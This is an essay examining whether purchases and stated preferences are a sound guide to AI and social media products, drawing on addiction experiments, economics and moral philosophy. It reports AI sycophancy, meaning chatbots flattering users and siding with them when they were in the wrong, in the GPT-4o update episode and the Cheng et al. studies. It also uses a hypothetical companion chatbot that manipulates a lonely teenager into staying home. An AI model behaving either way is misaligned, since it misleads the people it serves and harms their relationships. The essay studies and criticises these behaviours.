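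In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how much people use apps against their own wishes. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through online advertisements and had them install software that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from that time. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. They still spent 19 minutes a day less than the other participants in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which suggests that part of the use was habit.

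The experimenters also let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for themselves, which in most cases they could not immediately override. Although nobody paid them to, 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept using them through the final weeks. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access, which someone who simply enjoys scrolling would have no reason to do.

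Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model to estimate that people would use the apps 31 percent less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. That estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and people who answer an advertisement for such a study are not typical. The 22-minute figure is more reliable because it comes directly from the experiment, although the researchers had guided participants through setting their limits.

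People can use a product more than they would like and still be glad to have it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that self-control problems cost each user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. Participants paid to cut back could concentrate better but reported no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. So viewing time substantially overstated how much use these people wanted, although they did want most of their use.

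### Leaving alone and leaving together

Part of that $50 billion to $300 billion range comes from an experiment on what people must be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, show why this can be misleading. They asked American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, about giving up the platform for four weeks under three conditions. The average answers were:

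| Condition | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers have asked the other participants to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

For the first two questions, a computer would draw a random offer, and a selected student would receive it if it was at least as much as they had asked for. Asking for more could lose the student the deal without raising the payment, so students had a reason to answer honestly. For the third, the researchers said they would pick one student to decide for everybody and would pay the others just enough to make up for their loss.

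The usual method uses only the first row, which puts the value of four weeks of TikTok at $55 for the average user. But a student who quits by herself also misses whatever her friends are watching and talking about. If she would be $24 better off with nobody on TikTok, and needs $55 to quit by herself, then being the only one without it must be $79 worse for her than nobody having it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. People choose to use a product although they would be better off if nobody used it, and this can happen even if they aren't weak-willed or misinformed.

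The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Sixty percent of the TikTok users would pay to have everyone leave, compared with 46 percent of the Instagram users, and the median Instagram user put a small positive value on keeping the platform. Only about half of the eligible users agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the platforms more than those who agreed. No mass departure happened, because the researchers would have arranged one only if two-thirds of the students at a university had signed up, and no university reached that share. Participants in the Instagram study had, however, put the chance at 45 percent on average.

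The researchers also asked students about navigation apps, which people can give up without being left out of much. Students placed a clearly positive value on these apps even when everyone would lose them, so the questions probably don't make a product look bad just because it is popular.

A company can profit from such a trap. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that a company can raise demand for its product by making life worse for people who do not have it. One possible example is the green bubble in which an iPhone displays texts from Android phones, which makes it obvious who does not own an iPhone.

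AI assistants could create a similar trap wherever people use them to keep up with others. A student who likes to write her own essays might pay $20 a month for an assistant because classmates who use one have started to get better marks. She might pay more to take a course in which nobody had one. In sales figures, her subscription would look the same as that of a student who loves the product.

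### Flattering chatbots

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's instructions in response, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

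OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers, and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call".

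OpenAI inferred what users wanted from thumbs-up ratings, much as a seller might infer it from purchases. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". But OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other things, in the days after the release, before it changed course. So the episode is better evidence against relying on people's first reactions than against listening to users at all.

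Experiments show that people can prefer flattering advice even when it makes them behave worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time on average. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less. But if every available assistant flatters its users, we can learn little from a customer's choice among them about whether she would prefer a candid one.

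The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Participants who got the flattering answers:

- rated them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality
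- were 25 to 62 percent more convinced that they were in the right
- were 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship

In the two experiments that compared chatbot answers directly, participants who received flattery were 13 percent more likely than those who received criticism to say they would come back with similar questions. When participants wrote to the person they had quarrelled with, 75 percent of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had been flattered.

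In the live conversations, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, an earlier version of the study) told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither was a balanced adviser, so people may well like flattery better than condemnation and still like tactful honesty best. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral answers as agreement. The chatbot was also given only the user's side of the story, so it is hard to say who was right, and some of the participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

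The experiments provide better evidence of false beliefs. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and those who talked to the critical chatbot described it that way about as often. Someone who wants an impartial opinion but gets flattery can therefore leave satisfied without having received what she came for. Participants trusted advice less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but flattery affected their judgement just as strongly.

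Although the title mentions dependence, the researchers measured only whether people intended to return after a single exchange. That intention doesn't establish dependence, since people also intend to return to a good dentist. A better test of dependence on companion chatbots, which people use for company rather than for tasks, would adapt the social media experiments. Researchers could pay users to stay away for three weeks, see whether they used the chatbot less afterwards, and find out whether they would pay for a tool that limited their time on it.

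### When the product changes the buyer's tastes

Economists call preferences *endogenous* when the economy that is supposed to satisfy them also helps to form them. Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets and other economic institutions shape people's values and tastes. If he is right, we cannot judge an institution only by how well it satisfies preferences, because some of those preferences would be different under another institution.

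Imagine a man who rates an evening with friends at 8 and an evening with a companion chatbot at 5. He tries the chatbot during a lonely month. It is always available and never disagrees with him, and he gradually loses patience with people who do. A year later he rates an evening with the chatbot at 6 and an evening with his friends at 4. He now freely chooses the chatbot every time and would say in a survey that he is satisfied with it, but his best available evening has fallen from 8 to 6. He switched mainly because using the chatbot made him enjoy his friends less.

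His willingness to pay reveals only the comparison between 6 and 4. He would be willing to pay the same amount if the chatbot had given him confidence and he had come to enjoy every evening more. A taste formed by a product can be good, as people who learn to play the piano usually find. Allcott and colleagues similarly point out that habits can reflect learning or investment and do not necessarily make anyone worse off. Buyers' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that such a product was good for them, but no evidence that it was bad. It would help to know whether the man would have chosen this change beforehand, and whether his life is going well in ways that do not depend on his opinion of the chatbot, such as how he sleeps or whether he has anyone to call in an emergency.

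Changed tastes are harder to detect than weak self-control. People who scroll more than they want to will pay for a time limit, as the participants in the experiment did. The man with the chatbot does not want a limit, so nothing he buys will show that anything is wrong. Allcott and colleagues note that teenagers may not want such tools either, because they may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person.

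### Asking people, and overruling them

Asking people what they want is also unreliable, just as inferring it from their purchases is. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked TikTok users to rank several outcomes, 33 percent said they would most like to leave the platform while everyone else stayed. Only 8 percent were willing to do that for four weeks without being paid. The outcomes they ranked had no stated time limit, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large for something anyone could do for free.

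The study's other results cast as much doubt on surveys. A third of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, but when they thought their answer might have consequences, 60 percent chose to have everyone at their university leave it. Among Instagram users, 57 percent said they would prefer a world without it, but 46 percent chose to have everyone leave. A regulator would conclude from the survey that users disliked Instagram more, but from the choices that they disliked TikTok more.

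Somebody else could decide, but even well-meaning outsiders often have no better information than the company. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a browser add-on that reorders a user's feed for her benefit. If it relies only on her clicks, it will show her more of whatever she finds hard to resist, just as the platform does.

Outsiders also tend to set one rule for everyone, although people differ. Allcott and colleagues estimate that weak self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day to the social media use of 22 percent of participants, and more than 100 minutes for another 13 percent. A rule that cut everyone's use by 48 minutes, the average effect, would take away time the first group wanted and leave the second group with more than half of their excess use.

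OpenAI has promised to give its testers' judgement more weight, and to hold back an update because of their concerns even when users like it. Holding back the update would have been right in April 2025. But testers have their own tastes, and the same policy could lead OpenAI to hold back a warmer chatbot that would have been good for most people.

Markets therefore have the advantage of letting people buy protection against their own weaknesses. Companies already sell apps that block other apps, and users can choose the restrictions that suit them. Phones usually come with time limits, but their owners can override them at once. A limit that nobody can override may be so inconvenient that people stop using it. Allcott and colleagues are studying a compromise in which people can extend a limit after waiting between 2 and 20 minutes, by which time the temptation may have passed.

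Users could also limit flattery in advance. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. A user could tell an assistant in a calm moment to challenge her whenever she complains about a colleague, much as she might set a time limit on her phone for the evening. But people who set time limits already know that they spend too long on their phones, whereas a user who thinks her chatbot is objective has no reason to ask it for less flattery.

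## Whether satisfying preferences can replace moral judgement

Suppose every purchase recorded exactly what the buyer preferred, free of impulse, false belief and social pressure. The tracking claim would then be true, but the substitution claim would still need its own argument.

One hypothetical product is enough to test these arguments. A company sells a companion chatbot to lonely fifteen-year-olds. The chatbot is pleasant to talk to and very persuasive, and when a girl mentions that she might go to a classmate's party, it usually talks her into staying at home. She would pay up to $15 a month for it. The company charges $10 and spends $4 on running it. By assumption, she has thought about the party and genuinely prefers the chatbot.

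This does not tell us whether the company ought to sell it to her. That requires a further premise, perhaps that people should get whatever they prefer and can pay for, which is itself a moral judgement. The best defenders of markets have recognised this gap and tried to address it in quite different ways.

### Posner and the highest bidder

In *Utilitarianism, economics and legal theory*, Posner (1979), a law professor who later became a federal judge, proposed wealth maximisation as an ethical theory to rival utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise happiness. He defined wealth by willingness to pay, so a man who buys something for $4 when he would have paid $5 is $1 wealthier. On this definition, a society has maximised its wealth when everything belongs to whoever would pay most for it.

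The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the theory's best-known critic, explains in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980) how a judge would apply it to a confectioner whose noisy machine disturbs the doctor next door. The confectioner would lose $10 if he stopped the machine, and the doctor would lose $9 if it ran. If bargaining cost nothing, the machine would run whatever the court decided, because the confectioner could pay the doctor more than $9 to agree. But if bargaining cost more than $1, they wouldn't bargain. Under the theory, the judge should therefore imitate the market and give the right to the confectioner, who keeps his $10 while the doctor gets nothing.

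Posner thought this standard protected people better than utilitarianism. A utilitarian has to count the pleasure of sadists, which in principle could outweigh their victim's suffering if there were enough of them. Under Posner's system, the sadists would have to pay the victim enough to agree. In *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, Posner (1980) added an argument from consent. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint, and Posner held that people who lose under a wealth-maximising rule have often accepted the risk in much the same way, since the rule saved them money beforehand.

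He acknowledged the awkward results. In one of his examples, a poor family needs a scarce hormone to keep their child from being a dwarf, and a rich family wants it to add a few inches to a child of normal height. The rich family would pay more, so by his measure the hormone is worth more to them.

Dworkin replied with an example. Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, who pays nothing. Social wealth has gone up by $1. Dworkin thinks this increase is not a gain at all, so there is nothing to weigh against the injustice to Derek.

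A follower of Posner would say that no sensible legal system would let the tyrant do this, because voluntary sales are the best evidence of what people value. Dworkin calls this evasive. In his story we already know both prices, so we would learn nothing new from a sale. Making Amartya pay would not add to social wealth either, because it would only move dollars from one man to the other. Protecting Derek's property may well be a good long-run strategy for increasing wealth, but that doesn't explain why more wealth is worth having.

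Some readers will still feel that the transfer is an improvement. Dworkin suspects they assume Amartya will enjoy the book more, so he changes the story. Derek is now poor and ill, the book is one of his few comforts, and he would sell it only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and will probably never read it. The transfer still raises wealth by $1, but it leaves the two men less happy overall. Dworkin concludes that it is no more morally important for goods to belong to the highest bidder than to the person whose name comes first in the alphabet.

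The story is a stronger objection to the view that wealth is good in itself than to the more modest view, which Dworkin also describes, that wealth is worth pursuing because other good things tend to come with it. A judge might produce more happiness by following prices than by trying to maximise happiness directly. That is a respectable argument for using a proxy, but anyone who relies on it has to notice when wealth and happiness diverge, which requires a view about happiness that does not come from prices. Posner later retreated from wealth maximisation as a complete guide to justice.

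The companion shows how arbitrary the standard can be. Selling it to the girl creates $11 of wealth a month, the $15 it is worth to her minus the $4 it costs. Suppose her mother hates it and would pay $8 a month to be rid of it. The sale still creates $3 of wealth, so by that standard it should go through. If the mother gets a pay rise and would now pay $12, the sale loses $1 and should not go through, though nothing has changed for the girl. Posner could say that the law has never treated fifteen-year-olds as fully competent buyers. That is sensible, but it means deciding whose preferences to respect before adding anything up.

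### Gauthier's market without morality

The philosopher David Gauthier also thought that a perfect market could do without moral judgement, but he considered its results neither morally right nor wrong.

For Gauthier, morality is a constraint on self-interest, and people need it only where they would all do better by accepting it. Every factory owner saves money by releasing waste gas into the air, though all of them might be better off if none did. Gauthier (1982), in *No Need for Morality*, calls morality a "Visible Foot" that kicks people in the right direction where Adam Smith's invisible hand fails to lead them there. In a perfectly competitive market, each person does as well as possible given what the others do, and the result is also Pareto efficient, so there is nothing for a moral constraint to correct. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, calls such a market a "morally free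 zone".

He also had to show that the market treats people impartially, since a result can be efficient and still favour somebody. He compares each trader to Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, who uses his abilities as he likes and keeps what he makes. A trader in a perfect market does the same, except that he can exchange. Nobody forces him to deal, nobody imposes costs on him, and he receives as much as he adds to what the economy produces. Any other outcome would take something from a person who had already contributed its equivalent in value.

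Like the first welfare theorem, the argument assumes that there are no externalities. It also depends on other strict conditions:

- People own their abilities and other resources, and may use them freely.
- Each good benefits only the person who consumes it.
- Traders take no interest in the interests of the people they trade with.

Gauthier acknowledged that actual markets do not meet the conditions, and that earlier champions of laissez-faire had failed to see how common externalities are. What people own at the start needs its own moral defence, because trading produces a fair result only from a fair starting point. He was also uneasy about how much scarce talent can earn. The ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky earned far more than it would have taken to get him to play, because nobody else could play like him. Gauthier did not think this made the market unfair, but he called it unfinished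 business and said that if critics could find a weakness anywhere, it would be there. The owner of the only really charming chatbot would earn the same kind of premium.

The companion fails these conditions. The mother's distress is an externality, and so is the disappointment of a classmate who hoped that the girl would come. The company does meet the requirement that traders take no interest in each other, but it sells the girl the impression that somebody takes an interest in her. If she believes it, the sale is close to fraud, which Gauthier rules out. He also treats each person's considered preferences as fixed, derives everything else from them, and writes that people can hardly fail to identify with them. That is reasonable for an adult making a routine purchase, but a fifteen-year-old is still working out what she cares about, and the seller's product is helping her decide.

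On Gauthier's account, morality is needed wherever the conditions for a perfect market fail, as they do in the market for AI. So he offers little support to anyone who wants to leave decisions about AI to existing markets.

### Deals in place of moral argument

In *Efficient Isn’t Moral*, the economist Robin Hanson presents economic efficiency as a tool for finding win-win deals, which get people more of what they want. He does not claim that markets make morality unnecessary, and he says that efficiency is poorly suited to choosing moral acts. When the people making a deal do not want to be moral, he says, the deal predictably won't be moral either. But he thinks that people who argue about policy like to blur what they want with what is right, and he would rather they looked for deals.

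Moral convictions still count in these deals, because people want things for moral reasons. Someone who donates to help people in Africa wants the money to actually help them, whether or not she ever sees the result. Hanson would count even racists' preferences, because he thinks enough people object to racists getting their way that racists would get little from the deals.

This works surprisingly well for the companion. Suppose the mother would pay $8 a month for a version that never argues against going out, and the change would cost the company $5 a month. At any price in between, both are better off. The girl keeps her chatbot and gets to more parties, and nobody has to agree on what childhood is for. Trades like this could probably settle many disputes about AI products, which moral argument often settles worse or not at all.

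But the deal assumes that the company may discourage the girl from going out until somebody pays it to stop. If parents had a right to forbid the tactic, the company would have to buy that right from them, and the same mother who can spare only $8 might refuse to sell it for less than $200. Dworkin noticed the same gap in his own preferences. If he got Wimbledon tickets for £5 in the annual draw, he would not sell them for £50, yet he would not pay £20 for them if he lost. When the two figures are that far apart, the best deal depends on who holds the right at the start. A deal cannot settle who holds the right, because the parties have to know what they own before they can trade it.

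Another economist, Bryan Caplan, attacks Hanson on practical grounds. In *The Deal Delusion* he points out that people often have better ways to get what they want than bargaining, including persuasion, moralising, trickery and bullying. Catholics would be baffled if the Pope tried to bargain with them over abortion, but millions listen when he tells them that it is wrong. Caplan also suspects that Hanson favours deals for moral reasons, and that he thinks it right to keep agreements and wrong to fight somebody who offers reasonable terms. Deals depend on people keeping their word even when they would gain by breaking it, and it is not obvious that people in the habit of looking only for what they want would do so.

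### The same person as consumer and citizen

The philosopher Mark Sagoff once asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Far more of them expected to visit if Disney built the resort than if the valley stayed as it was. But when he asked whether the government was right to allow the resort, almost all of them said no.

Sagoff distinguishes what the students would enjoy as consumers from what they think, as citizens, the country ought to do. The second is a claim they can be wrong about and have to defend with reasons. He thinks an economist would be confusing two kinds of thing if they treated both as preferences, one for skiing and one for wilderness, and asked how much the students would pay for each. Nobody decides whether an economic theory is true by asking how much its supporters would pay to have it accepted, and economists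 who recommend pricing citizens' opinions defend that recommendation with arguments too.

Sagoff sees value in markets. As Resources' *Environmental Economics* explains, he complains that economists who calculate what people *would* choose are replacing free markets with central planning. He asks whether the efficient allocation they seek is more important than the freedom to choose that markets provide, and he doubts that satisfying preferences contributes much to social welfare.

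A father could buy the companion for his miserable son and still believe that no company should sell such a thing to children. If he buys it only because he is afraid of leaving his son out, he is in a trap like that of the TikTok users who would pay for everyone to leave. But a man with no children could hold the same view and have no purchase that conflicts with it, so even a perfect record of what people buy would not show what he believes.

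A serious objection to relying on citizens is that they can state opinions without giving anything up. The students gave up nothing by condemning the resort, and Instagram users were less hostile to the platform when they thought their answers might count. Hanson would say that people who will pay nothing for a conviction probably don't hold it strongly. This is a good reason to distrust easy answers to surveys, but a weaker reason to weigh convictions by money, since a rich man's passing dislike of chatbots could then outweigh a poor woman's considered view of them.

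### What people may sell

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson goes further than Sagoff. In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (1990) and later work, she argues that people value things in different *ways* as well as in different amounts. We use a rake, but we respect a colleague and love a friend. Markets suit things we simply use. A seller responds to what the customer wants without asking for her reasons, and an unhappy customer takes her money elsewhere, whereas friends ask for reasons and tend to stay and argue.

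On this view, knowing exactly how strongly the girl prefers the companion to the party does not help much. She is paying for something that resembles friendship from a seller that treats her wants as orders, and being willing to pay more does not make it any more like friendship.

A more contentious claim of Anderson's, as Pomona College's class handout *Anderson’s criticism of markets* puts it, is that allowing a market in something can make it impossible to value it in other ways, so restricting the market may leave people freer. This is partly a prediction, and it does not always hold. People pay therapists to listen and still have friends who listen for free. A girl with no friends may lose nothing by paying for company, and might learn how to talk to people. The prediction is more plausible if most of her classmates have companions too and have stopped giving parties.

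For a cleaner example, Satz (2023), in *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets*, imagines a market in votes where everybody is fully informed and nobody has more market power than anyone else. If one person does not care about the election and another cares a great deal, a sale satisfies both. Satz still objects, because voting is how people who count equally decide things together, and a vote is not entirely the voter's own property to sell. An economist could reply that the harm each sale does to other voters is an ordinary externality. But if a billionaire paid every citizen enough to agree, no loser would be left uncompensated, and most people would still think that something had gone wrong.

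Satz makes a similar argument about schools. The economist Milton Friedman proposed giving parents vouchers, which they could top up and spend at a school of their choice. Teaching is hard to judge from outside, so parents tend to judge a school by its pupils, whose test scores largely reflect their social class. Each parent acts sensibly for their own child, but together they sort children by class and race, and no single parent can prevent it. Satz thinks a democracy needs its children to mix, and that this can justify limiting parents' choice of school.

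She calls markets indispensable and warns that banning a harmful one can drive it underground. But she calls a market "noxious" when some of the people in it understand little of what they are agreeing to, or have far less power than the other side. A lonely child talking every night to software designed to persuade her has both disadvantages.

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski give the most direct reply to Anderson and Satz in their book *Markets without Limits*. They argue that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. Selling child pornography or a murder is wrong, but so is providing either for free, so payment is not what makes them wrong. They apply this even to votes. You may take $50 to vote for a good candidate if you may vote for that candidate unpaid, and if voting for a terrible candidate is wrong, it is still wrong without pay. Where a sale does seem objectionable,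 changing how it works may be enough to fix the problem. *Revisiting the Moral Limits of Markets* lists many things that can vary, including who takes part, the price and whether the parties use an auction or a lottery.

The principle helps show what is wrong with the companion. If a helpline volunteer kept talking a girl out of going to parties so that she would ring again, we would want him off the phones, even though he earns nothing by it. The problem is therefore what the chatbot does to her, and it would be acceptable to charge $10 a month for a companion that urged her to go to the party.

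The principle that people may do for money what they may do for free works less well for votes. I may vote as a friend advises, but no one has 10,000 friends who would do the same, whereas a buyer with $500,000 could buy 10,000 votes at $50 each. A sale that is harmless on its own can therefore be part of a harmful market. Even where the principle holds, it cannot replace moral judgement, because to apply it we must already know what people may do for free. Brennan and Jaworski have defended selling things against one kind of criticism, but they have given sellers no reason to stop asking whether the thing is wrong.

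### Whether trading changes how people behave

Money might also matter in another way. A company that charges by the month has a financial reason to keep the girl on the line, which the volunteer lacks. If trading makes people care less about those they harm, the payment changes the act. This worry is old, and the Coxford Lecture *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values* refers to Karl Polanyi's argument that a society controlled by markets alone would undermine itself.

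In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment, *Morals and Markets*. Some participants decided alone whether to spare a healthy young mouse or take €10 and have it killed, and 45.9 percent took the money. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, so the experiment saved some of them. Other participants had to trade. A seller had charge of a mouse and a buyer had €20. If they agreed on a price, the buyer paid it to the seller and kept the rest, and the mouse was killed. With one buyer and one seller, 72.2 percent of sellers were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. In a larger market, with seven buyers and nine sellers, 75.9 percent were.

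A gap of 26 to 30 percentage points is very large. Traders can share the blame with the other side and see other people trading, either of which might make killing a mouse seem more acceptable. But the traders had also gone through several rounds, while the people who decided alone did so once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir tested whether the repetition mattered. They reproduced the original pattern, then had people make the individual decision repeatedly. They concluded that repetition, rather than the market, had weakened people's scruples.

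In the same year, Christoph Huber and colleagues used many experimental designs, because any single one can mislead. They invited research teams to propose ways of testing whether competition affects moral behaviour, received 95 designs, and ran 45 of them, chosen at random, online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. That is a shift of roughly 4 percentage points in a yes-or-no choice on which people would otherwise split evenly. The results also varied between designs by much more than chance would explain, so no single experiment, including the one with the mice, is a safe guide to the general effect.

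This is weak evidence that markets corrupt people. Competition is also only one feature of a market, and an online game lasting a few minutes cannot show what twenty years in a sales department would do. The finding about repetition may be more worrying for the companion chatbot. Its developers decide repeatedly whether it should discourage a girl from going out, because they adjust it a little every week. If scruples fade with repetition, a charity that ran the chatbot would need to guard against this too.

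### Standards for the role an AI fills

Many AI researchers with no interest in markets have taken preferences as their target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "preferentist". In its usual form, it holds that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and that an aligned AI satisfies the preferences of its user or, if it serves many people, their combined preferences.

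They question the assumption of perfect measurement itself. To infer what someone wants from what she does, AI researchers often use a formula known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that she chooses option c, E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If the girl chooses the chatbot over a party 73 percent of the time, β could be 1 and the chatbot worth 1 unit more to her than the party, or β could be 2 and the difference half a unit. β could also be −1 and the party worth 1 unit more, which would mean that she tends to choose what she wants less. That last reading is silly, but it fits her choices as well as the others do, so an observer has to assume something about how sensible she is. Such an assumption is close to a judgement about what is good for her.

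People may also have no complete ranking of preferences to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that preferences change with context, and that some values have no common scale. The girl may never have weighed company at midnight against friends at school. If the chatbot makes her choose between them every evening, it partly creates the preference it then satisfies. Expected utility theory may describe consistent choice well, but it does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones.

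Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have each AI system follow standards that suit its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. We already judge people this way. We don't expect a good babysitter to do whatever the child likes best, or to maximise the combined satisfaction of the child and the parents. A reasonable standard for a teenager's AI companion might be that it should be pleased when she goes out. The company should build it that way even if she would pay a little less for it.

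An agreed standard can give a different answer from a sum of preferences, although a defender of preferences could say that they are the same thing under different names. Suppose that a persuasive companion makes nine girls slightly happier, by 2 units each, and seriously harms a tenth, who loses 15. The total rises by 3 units. But if people have to agree on a rule that each of them could accept, the tenth girl has a much stronger objection to allowing the companion than any of the others has to forbidding it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour agreements of this kind on the grounds that people are separate individuals whose gains and losses do not simply cancel out.

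Relying on roles has its own dangers. People once had definite standards for a good wife, and many wives would have been better off if someone had asked them what they preferred. The role of a companion chatbot is also too new to have settled standards, and parents, teenagers, psychologists and the company may not agree on any. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that they argue many points briefly and do not try to prove any single thesis. Their proposal still leaves many decisions to people's preferences. Once the companion has stopped talking the girl out of parties, she is the best judge of whether it should be funny, what they should talk about and whether it is worth $10 a month.

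## Harms and interests that no buyer pays for

The girl's mother could at least offer the company $8 a month to change its chatbot. Many of those whom AI affects cannot make an offer at all. Suppose a company wants to run an AI data centre on gas turbines at the edge of a village. It will pay for land, gas, chips and staff, because their owners will not part with them otherwise. Others with something at stake have no say in the price:

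- Bystanders, such as the villagers, will hear the turbines and breathe the fumes. They have money, but hundreds of them would have to agree on an offer.
- Future people will live with the carbon dioxide. Someone born in 2090 cannot bid for anything today.
- Animals, such as the otters in the stream that cools the machines, can suffer but cannot own anything.
- People without money will lose the bidding, like a farmer in Malawi who has only 10 cents to spend on an hour of computing that could diagnose his failing crop.
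- AI systems may or may not have welfare. If those in the building can suffer, they have no income to spend on avoiding it, and what they write about their feelings is poor evidence, because they learned to write from people.

Owners sometimes act in the interests of future buyers. A forester plants oaks that he will never fell, because he can sell the young woodland to someone who will. But nobody owns the climate, so nobody can make money by preserving it for future buyers.

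### Buyers who care about strangers

The market can still serve these interests if some buyers care about them. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of eggs. If enough shoppers want eggs from hens kept in humane conditions, farmers will provide those conditions. But shoppers can only act on what they know, and producers can often hide how they treat their animals.

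Even shoppers who know and care how hens are kept may spend too little on better conditions. Suppose that 1,000 people each eat the eggs of a different hen, and that decent conditions cost $10 a year per hen. Each person would pay 5 cents a year to improve the life of any one of the hens. Decent conditions for one hen are therefore worth $50 a year to the group, but no single person will pay the $10. Economists call this *free riding*, which means benefiting from what other people pay for without paying oneself. Yet all 1,000 people would vote for a law requiring decent conditions for every hen, because it would cost each of them $10 a year and give them something they value at $50.

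Some writers on AI conclude from people's spending that even perfectly aligned AI would mostly serve its owners' consumption. They argue that an AI that does whatever its owner wants is like extra wealth, which people spend mainly on themselves, their families and their friends. Gifts and charity made up only 3.1 percent of the median American household's spending in 2019, according to data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Americans are many times richer than their ancestors, but this has not made them highly altruistic. Few people would buy an AI that worked for all of humanity, just as few employers would hire a worker who did.

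The main example in this argument is meat. Many people who eat it dislike animal suffering, but giving up meat is a sacrifice and most of them don't make it. AI systems could end up in the same position as the animals. If systems that can suffer turned out to be more productive, or cheaper to train, buyers would have a reason to ignore their suffering. The concern is for those who have nothing to spend. Selfishness is not considered bad in itself, since a world of rich people who spend money on themselves may be no worse than one where they spend it on each other. Technology might also make it easier to be kind, as good artificial meat would, but on this argument it would be a mistake to count on that.

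The hen example shows a weakness in this reasoning. The thousand people look selfish when they buy ordinary eggs, but all of them would vote for the humane law. Household spending also leaves out taxes and unpaid help, so the 3.1 percent figure probably understates how much people care about strangers. The figure may be a better guide to what strangers can expect from a market, which responds to what people spend. Free riding cannot fully explain meat purchases, though, because voters could have restricted factory farming much more than they have.

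Another reply is that people's selfish wants may run out as they get richer. A family can live in only so many rooms, whereas some moral aims can absorb any amount of money, so those aims might eventually account for most spending. Suppose a family's spending could rise from $60,000 a year to $6 million. If it never wants more than $600,000 for itself, it has 90 percent left for everyone else. If it keeps giving away 3.1 percent, its gifts rise a hundredfold, from $1,860 to $186,000, but the number of animals or AI systems that serve the family may have grown just as much.

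There is little sign so far that selfish wants run out as people get richer. People today don't obviously give away a larger share of their income than their much poorer ancestors did. Some wants are also competitive, since only one family can have the best view in town, however rich everyone becomes.

### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows what happens when an AI system pursues a proxy that omits something people value. Much of the reasoning also applies to prices.

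In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, and more of any feature makes her better off. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. She cannot list everything she cares about, so she gives the machine a proxy that covers only some of the features. The machine then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

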